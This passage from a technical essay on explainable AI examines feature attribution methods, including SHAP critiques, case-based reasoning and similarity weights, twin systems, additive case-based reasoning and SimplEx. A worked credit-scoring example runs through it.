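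The critics accept Shapley's formula. Marques-Silva attributes the problem to the value function, and the group's repairs replace that function. An early repair replaced the model's output with 1 if the prediction matched the one to explain and 0 otherwise, then averaged as before. This removed the problem for classifiers with several numerical classes but not for yes/no classifiers. The later repair sets v(S) to 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. In the two-feature example, this gives the first feature 1 and the second 0. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also considers the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power that counts every set equally instead of every order.

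With the new value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. But the scores sum to 1 for every prediction, and none of them can be negative. They no longer have the units of the output, and they divide up responsibility for guaranteeing a prediction, not its distance from a reference. They therefore aren't additive contributions under the definition used so far. An applicant could learn from them which features guaranteed her refusal, but not how many points each one took off her score.

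The group's software, nuSHAP, tests sufficiency on a sample of cases and estimates the scores by sampling feature orders. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on 11 datasets. Their measure of overlap runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 and 0.70 for two decision trees, 0.53 and 0.37 for two logistic regressions, between 0.05 and 0.17 for three boosted tree models, and 0.00 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the tools, which seems too strong given the results for decision trees. Marques-Silva takes the low figures as proof that SHAP's results are poor, but the two tools compute different quantities, so they could disagree even if both worked perfectly.

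*Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on measuring responsibility for the answers to database queries, takes the criticism of SHAP seriously but points out that the remedy, a score that is zero exactly for irrelevant features, is hard to compute. Computing such a score is at least as hard as deciding whether a feature is relevant, because the score would show which features are relevant. That decision is NP-hard even for very simple kinds of classifier, which means that no known method is fast in all cases.

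nuSHAP avoids this cost because it checks only the sampled cases. A set of features counts as sufficient if every sampled case with the same values has the same prediction. If nobody else in the sample earns exactly 50,300, an applicant's income passes this test by itself, even if the model makes no use of income. Marques-Silva notes that the test can use conditions other than exact equality, such as a range of incomes, but someone then has to choose the ranges.

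## What neighbours and similarity weights explain in case-based reasoning

Anyone who uses sampled cases to test whether an applicant's features guarantee a prediction must choose which cases count as similar to hers. Case-based reasoning starts with the same choice, then uses the similar cases to make the prediction. Pradeep, Caro-Martínez and Wijekoon (2025), in *Empowering Explainable Artificial Intelligence Through Case-Based Reasoning*, describe a cycle of four steps. The system makes its prediction in the first two, by retrieving similar past cases and reusing their outcomes, adapted if necessary. It then revises any unsuitable result and retains the new case for later.

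### From distance to prediction

Suppose the lender has no formula, only a file of past applicants whom its loan officers scored by judgement. The system measures how far the new applicant is from everyone on file, often with a weighted Euclidean distance:

distance = √(w₁d₁² + w₂d₂² + … + wₙdₙ²)

Each d is the difference between the two applicants on one feature, and each w is that feature's similarity weight. Ahmed and colleagues use this distance in their flight-delay model and divide each numerical difference by the feature's range, so that the largest possible difference is 1. For a categorical feature, the difference is 0 if the two cases match and 1 if they don't.

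Incomes on file run from 10 to 110 thousand and missed payments from zero to five, so we divide the differences by 100 and 5. The similarity weights are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for missed payments. The new applicant has an income of 50 thousand and no missed payments. Past applicant D earned 6 thousand less and had missed one payment, so the scaled differences are 0.06 and 0.2, and the distance is √(0.6 × 0.06² + 0.4 × 0.2²) = 0.135.

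| Past applicant | Income (thousands) | Missed payments | Score | Distance with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Distance with weights 0.2 and 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 0 | 345 | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| B | 56 | 0 | 365 | 0.046 | 0.027 |
| C | 50 | 1 | 310 | 0.126 | 0.179 |
| D | 44 | 1 | 290 | 0.135 | 0.181 |
| E | 70 | 0 | 400 | 0.155 | 0.089 |

Everyone else on file is further away. The system then averages the scores of the k nearest cases, a method called k-nearest neighbours. With k = 3 and the first pair of weights, the neighbours are A, B and C, and the prediction is (345 + 365 + 310) / 3 = 340. With the second pair, E replaces C and the prediction is 370. If the outcomes were yes or no, the system would instead predict the most common outcome among the neighbours.

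### What a similarity weight does

The new weights raised the prediction by 30 points only by changing which neighbours were averaged. If the lender had instead raised income's weight from 0.6 to 0.9 and lowered the weight on missed payments to 0.1, the neighbours would still have been A, B and C, and the prediction would have stayed at 340. E replaces C when income's weight falls below the weight on missed payments, because C differs from the applicant by 0.2 on missed payments and E differs from her by 0.2 on income. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change the prediction, since the order of the distances would stay the same.

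We also can't learn from a similarity weight whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. The weight has no sign, because a negative weight would make people count as more alike the more they differed. The formula squares each difference, so incomes of 40 and 60 are equally far from 50. Suppose the lender replaces every score on file with 700 minus that score, so that high numbers mean high risk. This reverses every feature's effect on the outcome but leaves the similarity weights, the distances and the neighbours unchanged.

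This can mislead people who see only the retrieved cases. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, cite McSherry's warning that a feature value may be evidence against the prediction. For example, a lender might approve an applicant with one missed payment and show her an approved neighbour who had also missed one. She could think the missed payment was a reason for her approval, although it counted against both of them. McSherry addressed this by adding information about which values support the prediction, taken from a separate statistical model of the whole dataset.

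The weights also depend on the ranges, as weights in decision analysis do. If one person with an income of 1,010 thousand were added to the file, the range of incomes would grow from 100 to 1,000 and every scaled income difference would shrink to a tenth of its size. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, E would then be closer than C, so our applicant's score would rise from 340 to 370.

Pradeep and colleagues acknowledge that users may find it unclear how much each feature contributed to the ranking of the cases. We can calculate the contributions for this distance because its square is a sum with one term per feature. Missed payments account for 88% of the squared distance to D and income for 12%. But these are shares of the difference between two applicants, and they are not in units of the score. A feature on which the applicants match gets a share of zero, however strongly it affects the outcome.

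### Contributions from cases

The prediction is a sum of contributions from cases rather than features. Each neighbour contributes a third of its own score, so A, B and C contribute 115, 122 and 103 points of the 340. As with features, we can also measure contributions relative to a reference. Relative to the average score of 280, A contributes (345 − 280) / 3, or about +22 points, B contributes +28 and C contributes +10. These sum to 60, the difference between 340 and 280.

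Some systems give closer cases a larger share. If the shares are inversely proportional to distance, A contributes 69% of its score, B 23% and C 8%, and the prediction becomes 347. The similarity weights now affect each case's share as well as the choice of neighbours, but the shares still belong to cases rather than to features.

The lender can truthfully tell the applicant that C's record added 10 points to her score relative to the average, but it can't work out from this how many points came from her income. C probably contributed less than A and B because he had missed a payment, but his contribution reflects his whole record, not just the missed payment.

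A high similarity weight can even remove the evidence about a feature. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, none of the three neighbours has missed a payment, because similarity now depends mostly on matching the applicant's record of missed payments. These cases therefore can't show how a missed payment would have affected her prediction. Deriving feature contributions from a case-based prediction requires further steps and assumptions.

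### Where the weights come from

The simplest source of similarity weights is an expert. Ahmed and colleagues see an advantage in having one weight per feature, because someone who knows air traffic can directly raise the weight on a feature such as the delay of the same aircraft's previous flight. Systems can also learn weights from feedback on the cases they retrieve, or take them from another model, as Ahmed and colleagues took theirs from their tree ensemble.

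*How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks* (Keane and Kenny, 2019) traces the practice of borrowing weights from neural networks for explanation back to a South Korean group in the late 1990s. One of the group's measures, sensitivity, is the absolute change in the network's prediction when a feature is set to zero, averaged over the training data. For the original credit formula, it would be 3 × 40 = 120 for income and 40 × 1 = 40 for missed payments. These are the uncentred averages of value times weight from earlier, which mostly reflect that everyone has an income. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign before the number enters the distance formula.

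Similarity doesn't have to use feature weights. In 1999, Caruana and colleagues explained a neural network's predictions of deaths from pneumonia by finding patients who produced similar activity in its hidden layer. Such a system can find cases that the network treats alike, but it has no similarity weights that anyone could mistake for feature importance.

### Local weights and a retrieved reference

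Sensitivity gives one set of weights for all cases. Nugent and Cunningham computed a new set for each prediction of a neural network that estimates blood alcohol from a person's body weight, sex, meal, drinks and time spent drinking. Their system creates artificial cases by changing one feature of the person's case at a time, then fits a linear model to the network's predictions for them. LIME used much the same method eleven years later, but without changing only one feature at a time. The linear model's coefficients approximate the slopes of the network's output at the person's case. The system uses the sizes of these coefficients as similarity weights to retrieve the nearest real case from the network's training data.

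The local weights matter most for someone who has drunk nothing. The amount of alcohol is then the only feature with a sizeable coefficient, because body weight and sex can't change a reading of zero. Global weights would still favour neighbours of similar build.

The retrieval ignores the signs of the coefficients, but the system uses them in a short text that accompanies the retrieved case. In one example, the network predicts a reading of 26 for a man of 79 kg who had 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The retrieved man weighed 70 kg, had 9.6 units over 270 minutes and had a reading of 21. According to the text, the retrieved man's longer time and smaller amount both lower his reading. The text compares the two men by contributions but ranks features by weight, so it lists sex as the third most important feature even though both people are men and sex explains none of the difference between them.

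The system compares the two men by putting their differences into the local linear model, which multiplies each coefficient by the difference in that feature's value. The products are contributions with the retrieved case as the reference. A real person is arguably a better reference than an artificial average, since the user can look at his details. But the system reports only the direction of each effect. The gap between 26 and 21 can also include the network's error, because the retrieved man's reading comes from the data.

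A case that lies between the new case and the decision boundary can be more persuasive than the nearest case. Nugent and Cunningham describe work by Doyle and colleagues, who prefer to show such cases. If an applicant earns 50 thousand, the lender's past approval of an otherwise identical applicant who earned 45 thousand is a stronger argument for approval than the past approval of one who earned 56 thousand. This argument works only if we already know that higher income helps, and the similarity weights don't contain that information.

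### Twin systems

A twin system pairs an accurate but opaque model with a case-based system that uses the same data. The opaque model makes the predictions, and the case-based system retrieves cases to explain them. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found only 34 papers that paired a neural network with a case-based system in this way. Those papers described 21 separate systems. *Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) later extended the definition to counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would alter the prediction, and semi-factual explanations, which describe changes that would not.

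In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, Kenny and Keane (2019) proposed COLE, a method for retrieving cases. It replaces each feature value with the feature's contribution to the network's output, then looks for the nearest neighbours in the usual way.

In a linear model, this is another way of choosing similarity weights. Two applicants' contributions from a feature differ by the model's weight times the difference in their values, whichever reference we use. The distance between their contributions is therefore

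distance = √(sum of weight² × difference in value²)

The similarity weights are the squares of the model's weights, which removes the signs. For the original credit formula, C is 40 points from our applicant and E is 60. Because both distances are in points of score, we no longer need the ranges, and the millionaire has no effect.

In a non-linear model, contributions carry more information than any fixed set of weights. On the bent income curve, each thousand adds 3 points up to an income of 40 and 1 point after that. An applicant who earns 50 is therefore 20 points from someone who earns 70 and 40 points from someone who earns 30. Both incomes differ from hers by the same amount, so with a global weight the two people are equally similar to her. The same is true with a local weight taken from the slope at 50.

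Kenny and Keane compared the approaches on seven datasets. They measured agreement, the proportion of test cases for which the nearest neighbours gave the same prediction as the network. The table splits their results by type of dataset.

| How the system chose neighbours | All seven datasets | Four yes/no datasets | Three with more classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.911 | 0.947 | 0.863 |
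| Global weights: sensitivity | 0.944 | 0.952 | 0.933 |
| Global weights: small input changes | 0.949 | 0.966 | 0.926 |
| Global weights: network connections | – | 0.954 | – |
| Local weights: LIME | 0.933 | 0.960 | 0.898 |
| Contributions: layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.979 | 0.967 | 0.994 |
| Contributions: integrated gradients | 0.987 | 0.977 | 1.000 |
| Contributions: DeepLIFT | 0.990 | 0.983 | 1.000 |

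DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation compute contributions by working backwards from the network's output. All three contribution methods beat every set of weights, though the lead is small on the yes/no datasets. LIME's local weights did worse overall than the two global methods tested on all seven datasets, so the advantage comes from using contributions, not just from using local information.

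Retrieval by DeepLIFT contributions had an average agreement of 0.996 on image classifiers, compared with 0.849 for retrieval by the network's internal activations. When one network mistook a handwritten 6 for a 0, the system retrieved three training images of zeros that looked like sixes. These images make the mistake understandable, which a list of pixel scores probably would not.

However, high agreement is partly built into the method. Additive contributions sum to the output minus the reference output, so two cases with identical contributions must have identical outputs. With more than two classes, COLE also computes the contributions to the class the network predicted, which helps to separate cases with different predictions. Kenny and Keane suggest that the additional weights in these networks' output layers also contribute to the better results with more than two classes. They also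 removed training cases that the network had misclassified, but report that keeping them lowered agreement and did not appreciably change the ranking of the methods.

They take high agreement as a sign that the extracted weighting is faithful to the network. I think this goes too far for contributions. An attribution method could always give income the whole gap between the prediction and the reference. On a yes/no dataset, a case's nearest neighbours under this method would be the cases with the closest outputs, so agreement would be almost perfect even if the network ignored income.

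Ahmed and colleagues asked whether retrieved examples can support feature attributions. In a twin system, the attributions determine which examples the user sees, so citing those examples as evidence for the attributions would be circular. If a method wrongly credits 12 points to rent, the system will tend to retrieve people whose rent got similar credit, and the user may take their similar rents as confirmation.

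Ahmed and colleagues also object to the premise that the case-based twin is the less accurate model. Their case-based model had an average error of 5.82 minutes, compared with 9.22 for the tree ensemble. If the interpretable model predicts better, the lender or airline can use it directly and needs no twin. Ahmed and colleagues accept that a twin would have been preferable if the case-based model had been less accurate. But the comparison was uneven, because they tested the ensemble on days from months it had not seen, whereas the case-based model predicted each case from all the others, which could include flights from the same day.

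### Objections to explaining by cases

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, argues that developers should not explain a model by similar cases unless the model is k-nearest neighbours or something close to it. He accepts that the explanation is sound for k-nearest neighbours, because the similar cases produce the prediction. An explanation that implies the same of other models misdescribes them.

Because of this mismatch, the cases cited in an explanation can contradict the prediction. In an earlier study, Dodge and colleagues explained predictions of reoffending with statements such as that 6 out of 10 people identical to the defendant had reoffended. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the people with identical features had the label that the model predicted. Even when most of the cases agree with the prediction, Dodge considers them weak evidence, because a few examples can't prove that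 a decision was right.

He also objects to the reliance on distance. A difference of 5 thousand in income may change the decision near an approval threshold but never far from it, so the same distance can matter for one applicant and not for another. Missing features make this worse. A system that doesn't record debts will present two applicants with identical files as close precedents for each other, even if their debts are very different.

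His remaining objections are practical. He cites two user studies in which case-based explanations did worst of the four kinds tested, and a third in which examples seemed to persuade people to follow advice even when it was wrong. Pradeep and colleagues cite the third study in favour of examples. The method also requires access to the training data and permission to show it, and someone may still be able to identify a past applicant from her other details after her name is removed.

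Pradeep and colleagues distinguish twins from what they call a pure system, in which the same retrieved cases produce both the prediction and the explanation. The charge of unsoundness doesn't apply to a pure system, but it does apply to twins, where a separate model makes the prediction. High agreement between the twins reduces the number of contradictions, but the neighbours still aren't the network's reasons for its prediction. A contradiction can still be useful to an auditor, who would want to know that most people identical to the defendant had a different outcome.

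The survey also recommends removing outdated, redundant and noisy cases from the file. This should make the neighbours more relevant, but it is risky if "noisy" comes to mean any case that disagrees with the model. Merging several records into one general case could help with privacy, but it would lose what Nugent and Cunningham call the great strength of case-based explanation, that the cases are real.

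For models that don't predict from neighbours, influence functions are a better answer to Dodge's main objection. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer removed one training case or gave it more weight. This measures the case's effect on the trained model, while similarity measures only how closely it resembles the new case. Pradeep and colleagues suggest using the two together, but an influence score, like a neighbour's share of an average, applies to a whole case and doesn't divide the effect among its features.

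To cover features as well, they propose hybrid systems that add a method such as SHAP or LIME. In their example of predicting adverse drug reactions, SHAP identifies the most influential clinical features, and the system then measures similarity on those features alone. A doctor would see both the SHAP scores and similar patients, but the patients would match on those features because SHAP had selected them.

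## Deriving feature contributions from a case-based prediction

A hybrid system gets its feature contributions from SHAP or LIME. Islam and colleagues wanted contributions that come from the case-based system itself. That system's similarity weights are the same for every case, so they describe how it judges similarity in general but can't explain a single prediction as additive contributions do. Islam and colleagues therefore convert the weights into contributions with a method they call additive case-based reasoning, and use these contributions as a baseline for judging SHAP and LIME.

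### Additive case-based reasoning

The method has three steps:

1. Predict the outcome by averaging the outcomes of the three nearest cases.
2. Multiply each of the new case's feature values by that feature's similarity weight.
3. Multiply all of these products by one number, chosen so that they sum to the prediction.

As a formula,

contribution of feature i = wᵢxᵢ × prediction / (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

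Suppose a case has two features with values 4 and 2, the similarity weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the neighbours' average outcome is 12. Multiplying each value by its weight gives 3 and 0.5, which sum to 3.5. Multiplying both products by 12 / 3.5 gives contributions of 10.29 and 1.71, which sum to 12.

Unlike similarity weights, these numbers are in the units of the prediction, such as minutes of delay. They sum to the whole prediction rather than to its difference from a reference prediction. As with value times weight in a linear model, the implicit reference is a case with zero for every feature. The method in effect assumes that the prediction for that case is also zero, although a prediction based on the stored cases may be quite different.

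### Tests on flight delays

Islam and colleagues started with records of European flights between May and October 2019 and grouped them into six clusters. Because such data are often confidential, they built a synthetic dataset. They picked 300 flights from each cluster and made 100 copies of each flight, adding random noise to the numerical features, which gave 180,000 rows. They assigned each row a random delay from its cluster's range. They then trained XGBoost, a program that builds ensembles of decision trees, on 144,000 of the rows and used its importance scores as the similarity weights.

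On the other 36,000 rows, the case-based model had an average error of 0.167 minutes, compared with 0.152 for XGBoost. The two models' predictions never differed by more than 1.22 minutes, and Islam and colleagues regard the models as functionally equivalent. This agreement supports the total that the method divides among the features, but it is weaker evidence for the division itself, because two models can make the same predictions from different features if those features are strongly correlated.

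To test the division, they took the five features a method ranked highest and the five it ranked lowest. They multiplied each feature's value by each whole number from two to six, leaving the other features unchanged, and measured the average change in XGBoost's prediction. A good ranking should put the features with the largest effects at the top.

| Ranking | Rows | Change from top five | Change from bottom five |
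|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost importance | All clusters | 27.0% | 15.7% |
| XGBoost importance | Single clusters | 15.6–17.8% | 16.8–23.4% |
| Additive case-based reasoning | All clusters | 27.0% | 15.9% |
| Additive case-based reasoning | Single clusters | 27.0% | 15.7% |
| SHAP | All clusters | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| SHAP | Single clusters | 23.1–27.0% | 15.6–15.8% |
| LIME | All clusters | 20.8% | 18.2% |
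| LIME | Single clusters | 26.0–27.0% | 15.7–15.9% |

Within single clusters, XGBoost's importance ranking failed the test, while additive case-based reasoning passed it every time. But the figures for additive case-based reasoning in each cluster, 27.0% and 15.7%, match those of XGBoost's importance ranking over all clusters, so the method probably picked much the same features everywhere, the ones with large global weights. The test also suits a ranking by value times weight, since multiplying a large value by six changes it more than multiplying a small one, and a value of zero doesn't change at all.

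Islam and colleagues then compared SHAP's and LIME's rankings with the baseline's, using a score that reaches 1 for perfect agreement. SHAP averaged 0.852 and LIME 0.844. SHAP had the same top five features as the baseline, in a different order, and LIME shared three of the five. In the earlier workshop paper, Ahmed and colleagues found that LIME scored higher on their full test set, with 0.819 to SHAP's 0.806. Both differences are too small to show clearly which method agrees better with the baseline. The perturbation test is better evidence for SHAP, because it doesn't use the baseline. The gap between top and bottom features is 8.4 percentage points wider for SHAP than for LIME when all clusters are combined. Within single clusters, though, SHAP's lead is at most 1.2 points, and LIME did better in one of the six.

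Another comparison tested whether a feature's contributions vary as much as its values within a cluster. It measured variation as the difference between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. Additive case-based reasoning, the baseline, matched best, followed by SHAP and then LIME. The baseline's good match is largely a result of its design, because within a cluster of similar flights it does little more than multiply the values by a constant, which leaves this ratio unchanged.

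Correct contributions can fail this comparison. Suppose the middle half of incomes in one cluster runs from 45 to 55, which gives a ratio of 10 / 100 = 0.1. Under the original credit formula, the income contributions relative to the average applicant run from 15 to 45, which gives a ratio of 30 / 60 = 0.5. Those contributions are exactly right for the model, but they would count as unstable under this measure.

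### What the cases determine

Islam and colleagues don't report how recording a feature differently affects the contributions, but the two-feature example shows that it can change them. Adding 10 to the first feature in every case, including the new one, is equivalent to measuring it from a different zero point. The differences between cases stay the same, so the neighbours and the prediction of 12 do too. But the new case's products become 10.5 and 0.5, so its contributions change from 10.29 and 1.71 to 11.45 and 0.55.

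In a linear model, such a shift changes the value and the reference value equally, so the contribution stays the same. Islam and colleagues' method doesn't meet "input invariance", which they list among the criteria researchers use to evaluate explanations. This criterion requires the explanation to stay the same when a shift leaves the model's predictions unchanged.

Units cause a similar problem if the distance divides each difference by the feature's range, as in Ahmed and colleagues' model. Suppose the similarity weights are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for missed payments, and an applicant with an income of 50 thousand and one missed payment has a predicted score of 304. Multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives 30 and 0.4, so income contributes 300 points and the missed payment 4. If the lender records income in hundreds of thousands, the distances don't change, but the products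 become 0.3 and 0.4 and the contributions become 130 and 174.

The missed payment gets a positive contribution in both versions, although the people on file with missed payments have lower scores. The contributions can't reflect this because the neighbours' outcomes affect only the total. If the lender replaced every score on file with 700 minus that score, the prediction would change from 304 to 396, and income measured in thousands would still get 98.7% of the prediction.

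Negative feature values, which can occur when a feature is the difference between a scheduled and an actual time, can make the contributions very large. If the second feature in the earlier example were −11 instead of 2, the products would be 3 and −2.75. They sum to 0.25, so the method would multiply each by 48 to reach a prediction of 12, giving contributions of 144 and −132.

The formula also explains why the method's local and global rankings tend to agree. The multiplier is the same for all of a case's features, so it doesn't affect their order, which depends only on value times weight. Suppose two features always have values between 40 and 50, and their weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The first product is then at least 24 and the second at most 20, so the first feature ranks higher for every case, whatever the outcomes are.

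Islam and colleagues treat this agreement as a qualification for a baseline. I think it is a weak qualification, because correct local rankings can differ from the global ranking. In the original credit formula, the payment record contributed more than income for the first applicant and nothing for the second, and both results were correct.

The synthetic data don't include true contributions either, because a row's delay depends on its cluster and on chance rather than on a known formula for its features. So when SHAP disagrees with the baseline, we can't conclude that SHAP is wrong. Shifting a feature's zero point would change the baseline and hence SHAP's agreement score, even though a tree ensemble's splits would shift with the data and its SHAP values would stay the same.

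Ahmed and colleagues were more cautious in 2022, writing that it was unclear whether their additive model met the conservation principle, which they took from Letzgus and colleagues, and so whether it was a valid benchmark. The principle requires contributions to sum to the prediction in its own units. Rescaling ensures that they do, but any other pair of numbers that sums to 12 would also satisfy the principle.

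### Shapley values of a case-based predictor

A case-based system takes in feature values and returns a number, so we can compute Shapley values for it as for any other model. We replace some of the new case's values with reference values, let the system retrieve neighbours for the altered case, and record the prediction.

Suppose the file contains four cases:

| First feature | Second feature | Outcome |
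|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12 |

The system uses one neighbour and equal similarity weights. The new case is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0). Changing the first feature from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 6 if we change it first and by 10 if we change it second, so its contribution is the average, 8. Changing the second feature raises the prediction by 2 if we change it first and by 6 if we change it second, so its contribution is 4. The two contributions add up to 12, the full difference between the predictions for the new case and the reference.

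The rescaling method gives 6 and 6, since the values and the weights are equal. If we swap the outcomes of the two middle cases, the Shapley values become 4 and 8, but the rescaled contributions remain 6 and 6. Subtracting the reference values before rescaling would solve the problem of the zero point, but the result would still be 6 and 6, because the method does not use the outcomes of the middle cases.

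The Shapley values depend on the reference. Relative to (1, 0), whose prediction is 6, the contributions are 0 and 6. Relative to the average prediction over all four cases, which is 5, they are 4.5 and 2.5.

The calculation also needs suitable cases. Without the two middle cases in the file, the system has to predict (1, 0) and (0, 1) from the remaining two. If the first feature has the larger similarity weight, the case nearest to (1, 0) is (1, 1), and the case nearest to (0, 1) is (0, 0). The first feature then gets all 12 points. If the second feature has the larger weight, it gets all 12 instead. The prediction for (1, 1) is 12 either way, so the split depends only on the similarity weights.

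We can check for this by measuring how far each altered case is from its neighbours. A case-based system always returns a prediction, even for a combination of values that is not close to any stored case, and a contribution that depends on such predictions has little evidence behind it.

Computing time is another obstacle. The 42 features in the flight data form more than four trillion sets, and each set requires a search through the file. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about 15 or 20 features. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard in general. Larger problems require either estimates from a random sample of feature orders or a method that exploits the model's structure.

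*TokenShapley* (2025) explains that a method called KNN-Shapley divides the credit among the training cases. It would show the lender how much applicant C mattered, but not how much income did.

### Dividing each case among its features

SimplEx, which Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), divides credit among cases and features together. It explains neural networks whose last step is a linear function of the latent representation, a list of numbers that the network computes from the input.

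The user chooses a collection of cases, the corpus. SimplEx approximates the new case's latent representation with a weighted average of theirs, using shares that are never negative and sum to 1. Because the network's last step is linear, averaging the cases' outputs with the same shares approximates its prediction for the new case. SimplEx then compares each case in the average with a reference input. It divides the difference in latent representation among the case's features by adding up slopes along a straight line between the two inputs, as integrated gradients do. It then multiplies the results by the case's share.

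The original credit formula shows how the amounts fit together. The applicant with an income of 50 and no missed payments is an equal mixture of P, who earns 60, and Q, who earns 40, neither of whom has missed a payment. Relative to the average applicant, the amounts are:

| Case | Share | Income | Payment record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1/2 | +30 | +20 | +50 |
| Q | 1/2 | 0 | +20 | +20 |
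| Total | | +30 | +40 | +70 |

The right-hand column contains the case contributions, and the bottom row contains the feature contributions, which are the same as before. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the amounts sum to the whole difference from the reference if the mixture is exact. If it isn't, SimplEx reports the remaining distance.

However, the feature amounts describe the cases in the mixture, and these can reach the same latent representation as the new case from different feature values. Suppose the latent representation were just the score. Someone with an income of about 63 and one missed payment also scores 350, so he alone would match our applicant perfectly. His contributions are +70 for income and 0 for payment record, whereas hers are +30 and +40. Real latent representations contain many numbers, which makes such a match less likely. But Crabbé and colleagues acknowledge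 that the mixture may not be unique, and different mixtures can give different feature amounts.

The experiments used two networks. One predicted deaths from prostate cancer, with a corpus of 100 patients, and the other recognised handwritten digits, with a corpus of 1,000 images. About five cases were enough to approximate the networks' outputs almost perfectly, and SimplEx was more accurate than averaging the nearest neighbours in the latent space.

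To test the feature amounts, they blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in each corpus image and measured how much worse the mixture became. With few pixels removed, SimplEx's choices worsened the mixture more than those of integrated gradients, and with more pixels removed the two methods were equivalent. This is evidence that the amounts identify what makes the corpus images useful for representing the new image, but it doesn't directly test whether they identify what mattered in the new image itself.

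### Recent methods for nearest-neighbour classifiers

Some classifiers predict a category by a vote among the neighbours of a new case. *Beyond single-model XAI* notes that these models "still lack a proper feature importance approach" and proposes one. The method finds the new case's nearest neighbours in the predicted class and in the other class, then measures its average distance from each group on each feature. A feature's score is the average distance from the other-class group minus the average distance from the predicted-class group.

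Suppose a system approves an applicant whose scaled differences from the nearest approved case are 0.05 for income and 0 for missed payments. Her differences from the nearest refused case are 0.10 and 0.30. Subtracting the first pair from the second gives scores of 0.05 and 0.30, so her payment record separates her from the refused case more than her income does. Unlike the rescaling method, this calculation uses the recorded outcomes. But the paper then normalizes the scores to a vector of length 1, which gives 0.16 and 0.99. These numbers don't sum to a prediction or to a difference between predictions. In the paper's tests with three kinds of model, the nearest-neighbour explanations were on average the least stable under small changes to the input.

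A vote changes only in jumps, so its slopes are no use for explaining it. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites the classifier as a neural network that makes exactly the same decisions. The network's first layer has one linear unit for each pair of cases from opposite classes, and a unit's output is positive if the new case is closer to the member from the positive class.

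For a single pair, their formula is again weight × (value − reference). The weight is twice the difference between the two cases on that feature, and the reference can be the midpoint between them. Each contribution then simplifies to the squared difference from the refused case minus the squared difference from the approved case. For our applicant, this gives 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075 for income and 0.09 − 0 = 0.09 for her payment record. They sum to 0.0975, the difference between the two squared distances. These additive contributions therefore explain how much closer she is to approval than to refusal, not a score or a probability.

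A setting moves the reference from the midpoint towards a case with zero for every feature. Bley and colleagues found that intermediate settings gave the most accurate explanations. They measured accuracy by removing features in order of importance and checking how soon the classification changed. But moving the reference away from the midpoint makes the contributions depend on where each feature's zero lies, which brings back part of the problem with the rescaling method. Their method outperformed common general-purpose methods across a broad range of datasets, and an explanation takes about as much computation as two predictions.

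Two other recent approaches don't divide the prediction among features. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) studies the sets of feature values that guarantee a classification and the smallest change that would alter it. *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, Boström and colleagues, 2025) applies a nearest-neighbour classifier to a network's latent representations and gives each training case a share of the prediction. It presents these shares as a complement to feature attribution, especially where the features are hard to interpret.

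### When cases can support contributions

We can use the outcomes of the retrieved cases to divide a prediction among its features. One way is to fit a linear model to those cases. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) describes SLISE, which reports the fitted coefficients as attributions. SLISE resembles LIME but uses real cases from the dataset instead of artificial ones.

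We can do this by hand for the lender that has only a file of past applicants. The new applicant's three neighbours were A (income 48, score 345), B (income 56, score 365) and C (income 50, one missed payment, score 310). A and B both have clean records, and their incomes differ by 8 and their scores by 20, so we estimate 2.5 points per thousand of income. Someone with C's income and a clean record should score 350, so C's missed payment lowered his score by 40 points. Relative to the average applicant, the new applicant's income contributes 10 × 2.5 = 25 points and her payment record 40. Fitting all five cases in the earlier table by least squares gives 26 and 42. The rescaling method would attribute all 340 points of the prediction to her income and none to her payment record.

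This works because the neighbours differ in both features, and the two features don't always change together. It would fail with A, B and E as the neighbours, because all three have clean records. A large file doesn't help if the features always change together. If everyone with a clean record earned 50 and scored 350, and everyone with one missed payment earned 40 and scored 280, the file would strongly support the 70-point gap, but any division of that gap between income and payment record would fit the data.

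The 25 and 40 also describe the pattern in the neighbours' scores rather than the system's prediction. The fitted line gives the applicant 350 points, but the system predicts 340, the average of her three neighbours' scores. To explain the 340, a lender has to run the Shapley calculation on the case-based system itself, with a stated reference, and there must be real cases near the altered ones.

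Cases can support the feature contributions for a separate model, such as XGBoost, only if we use that model's predictions for those cases. The recorded outcomes show what happened to the people, which the model may have learned badly. The retrieval method also must not depend on the contributions being tested, but in COLE it does. A developer could retrieve pairs of real applicants who differ mainly in income, ask the model to score both, and compare the difference in scores with the difference implied by their income contributions. The two should match closely in an additive model, but they may not match where features interact, because a Shapley value averages a feature's effect over several starting points and a pair of applicants shows the effect from only one.

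## What a definition of attribution has to state

We can test an income contribution by scoring pairs of real applicants only if we know what the contribution measures, and the usual definition doesn't specify that. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) defines a feature attribution method as any mapping from a model and an input to one number per feature. It takes this definition from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022), whose version also includes a reference that a method may ignore.

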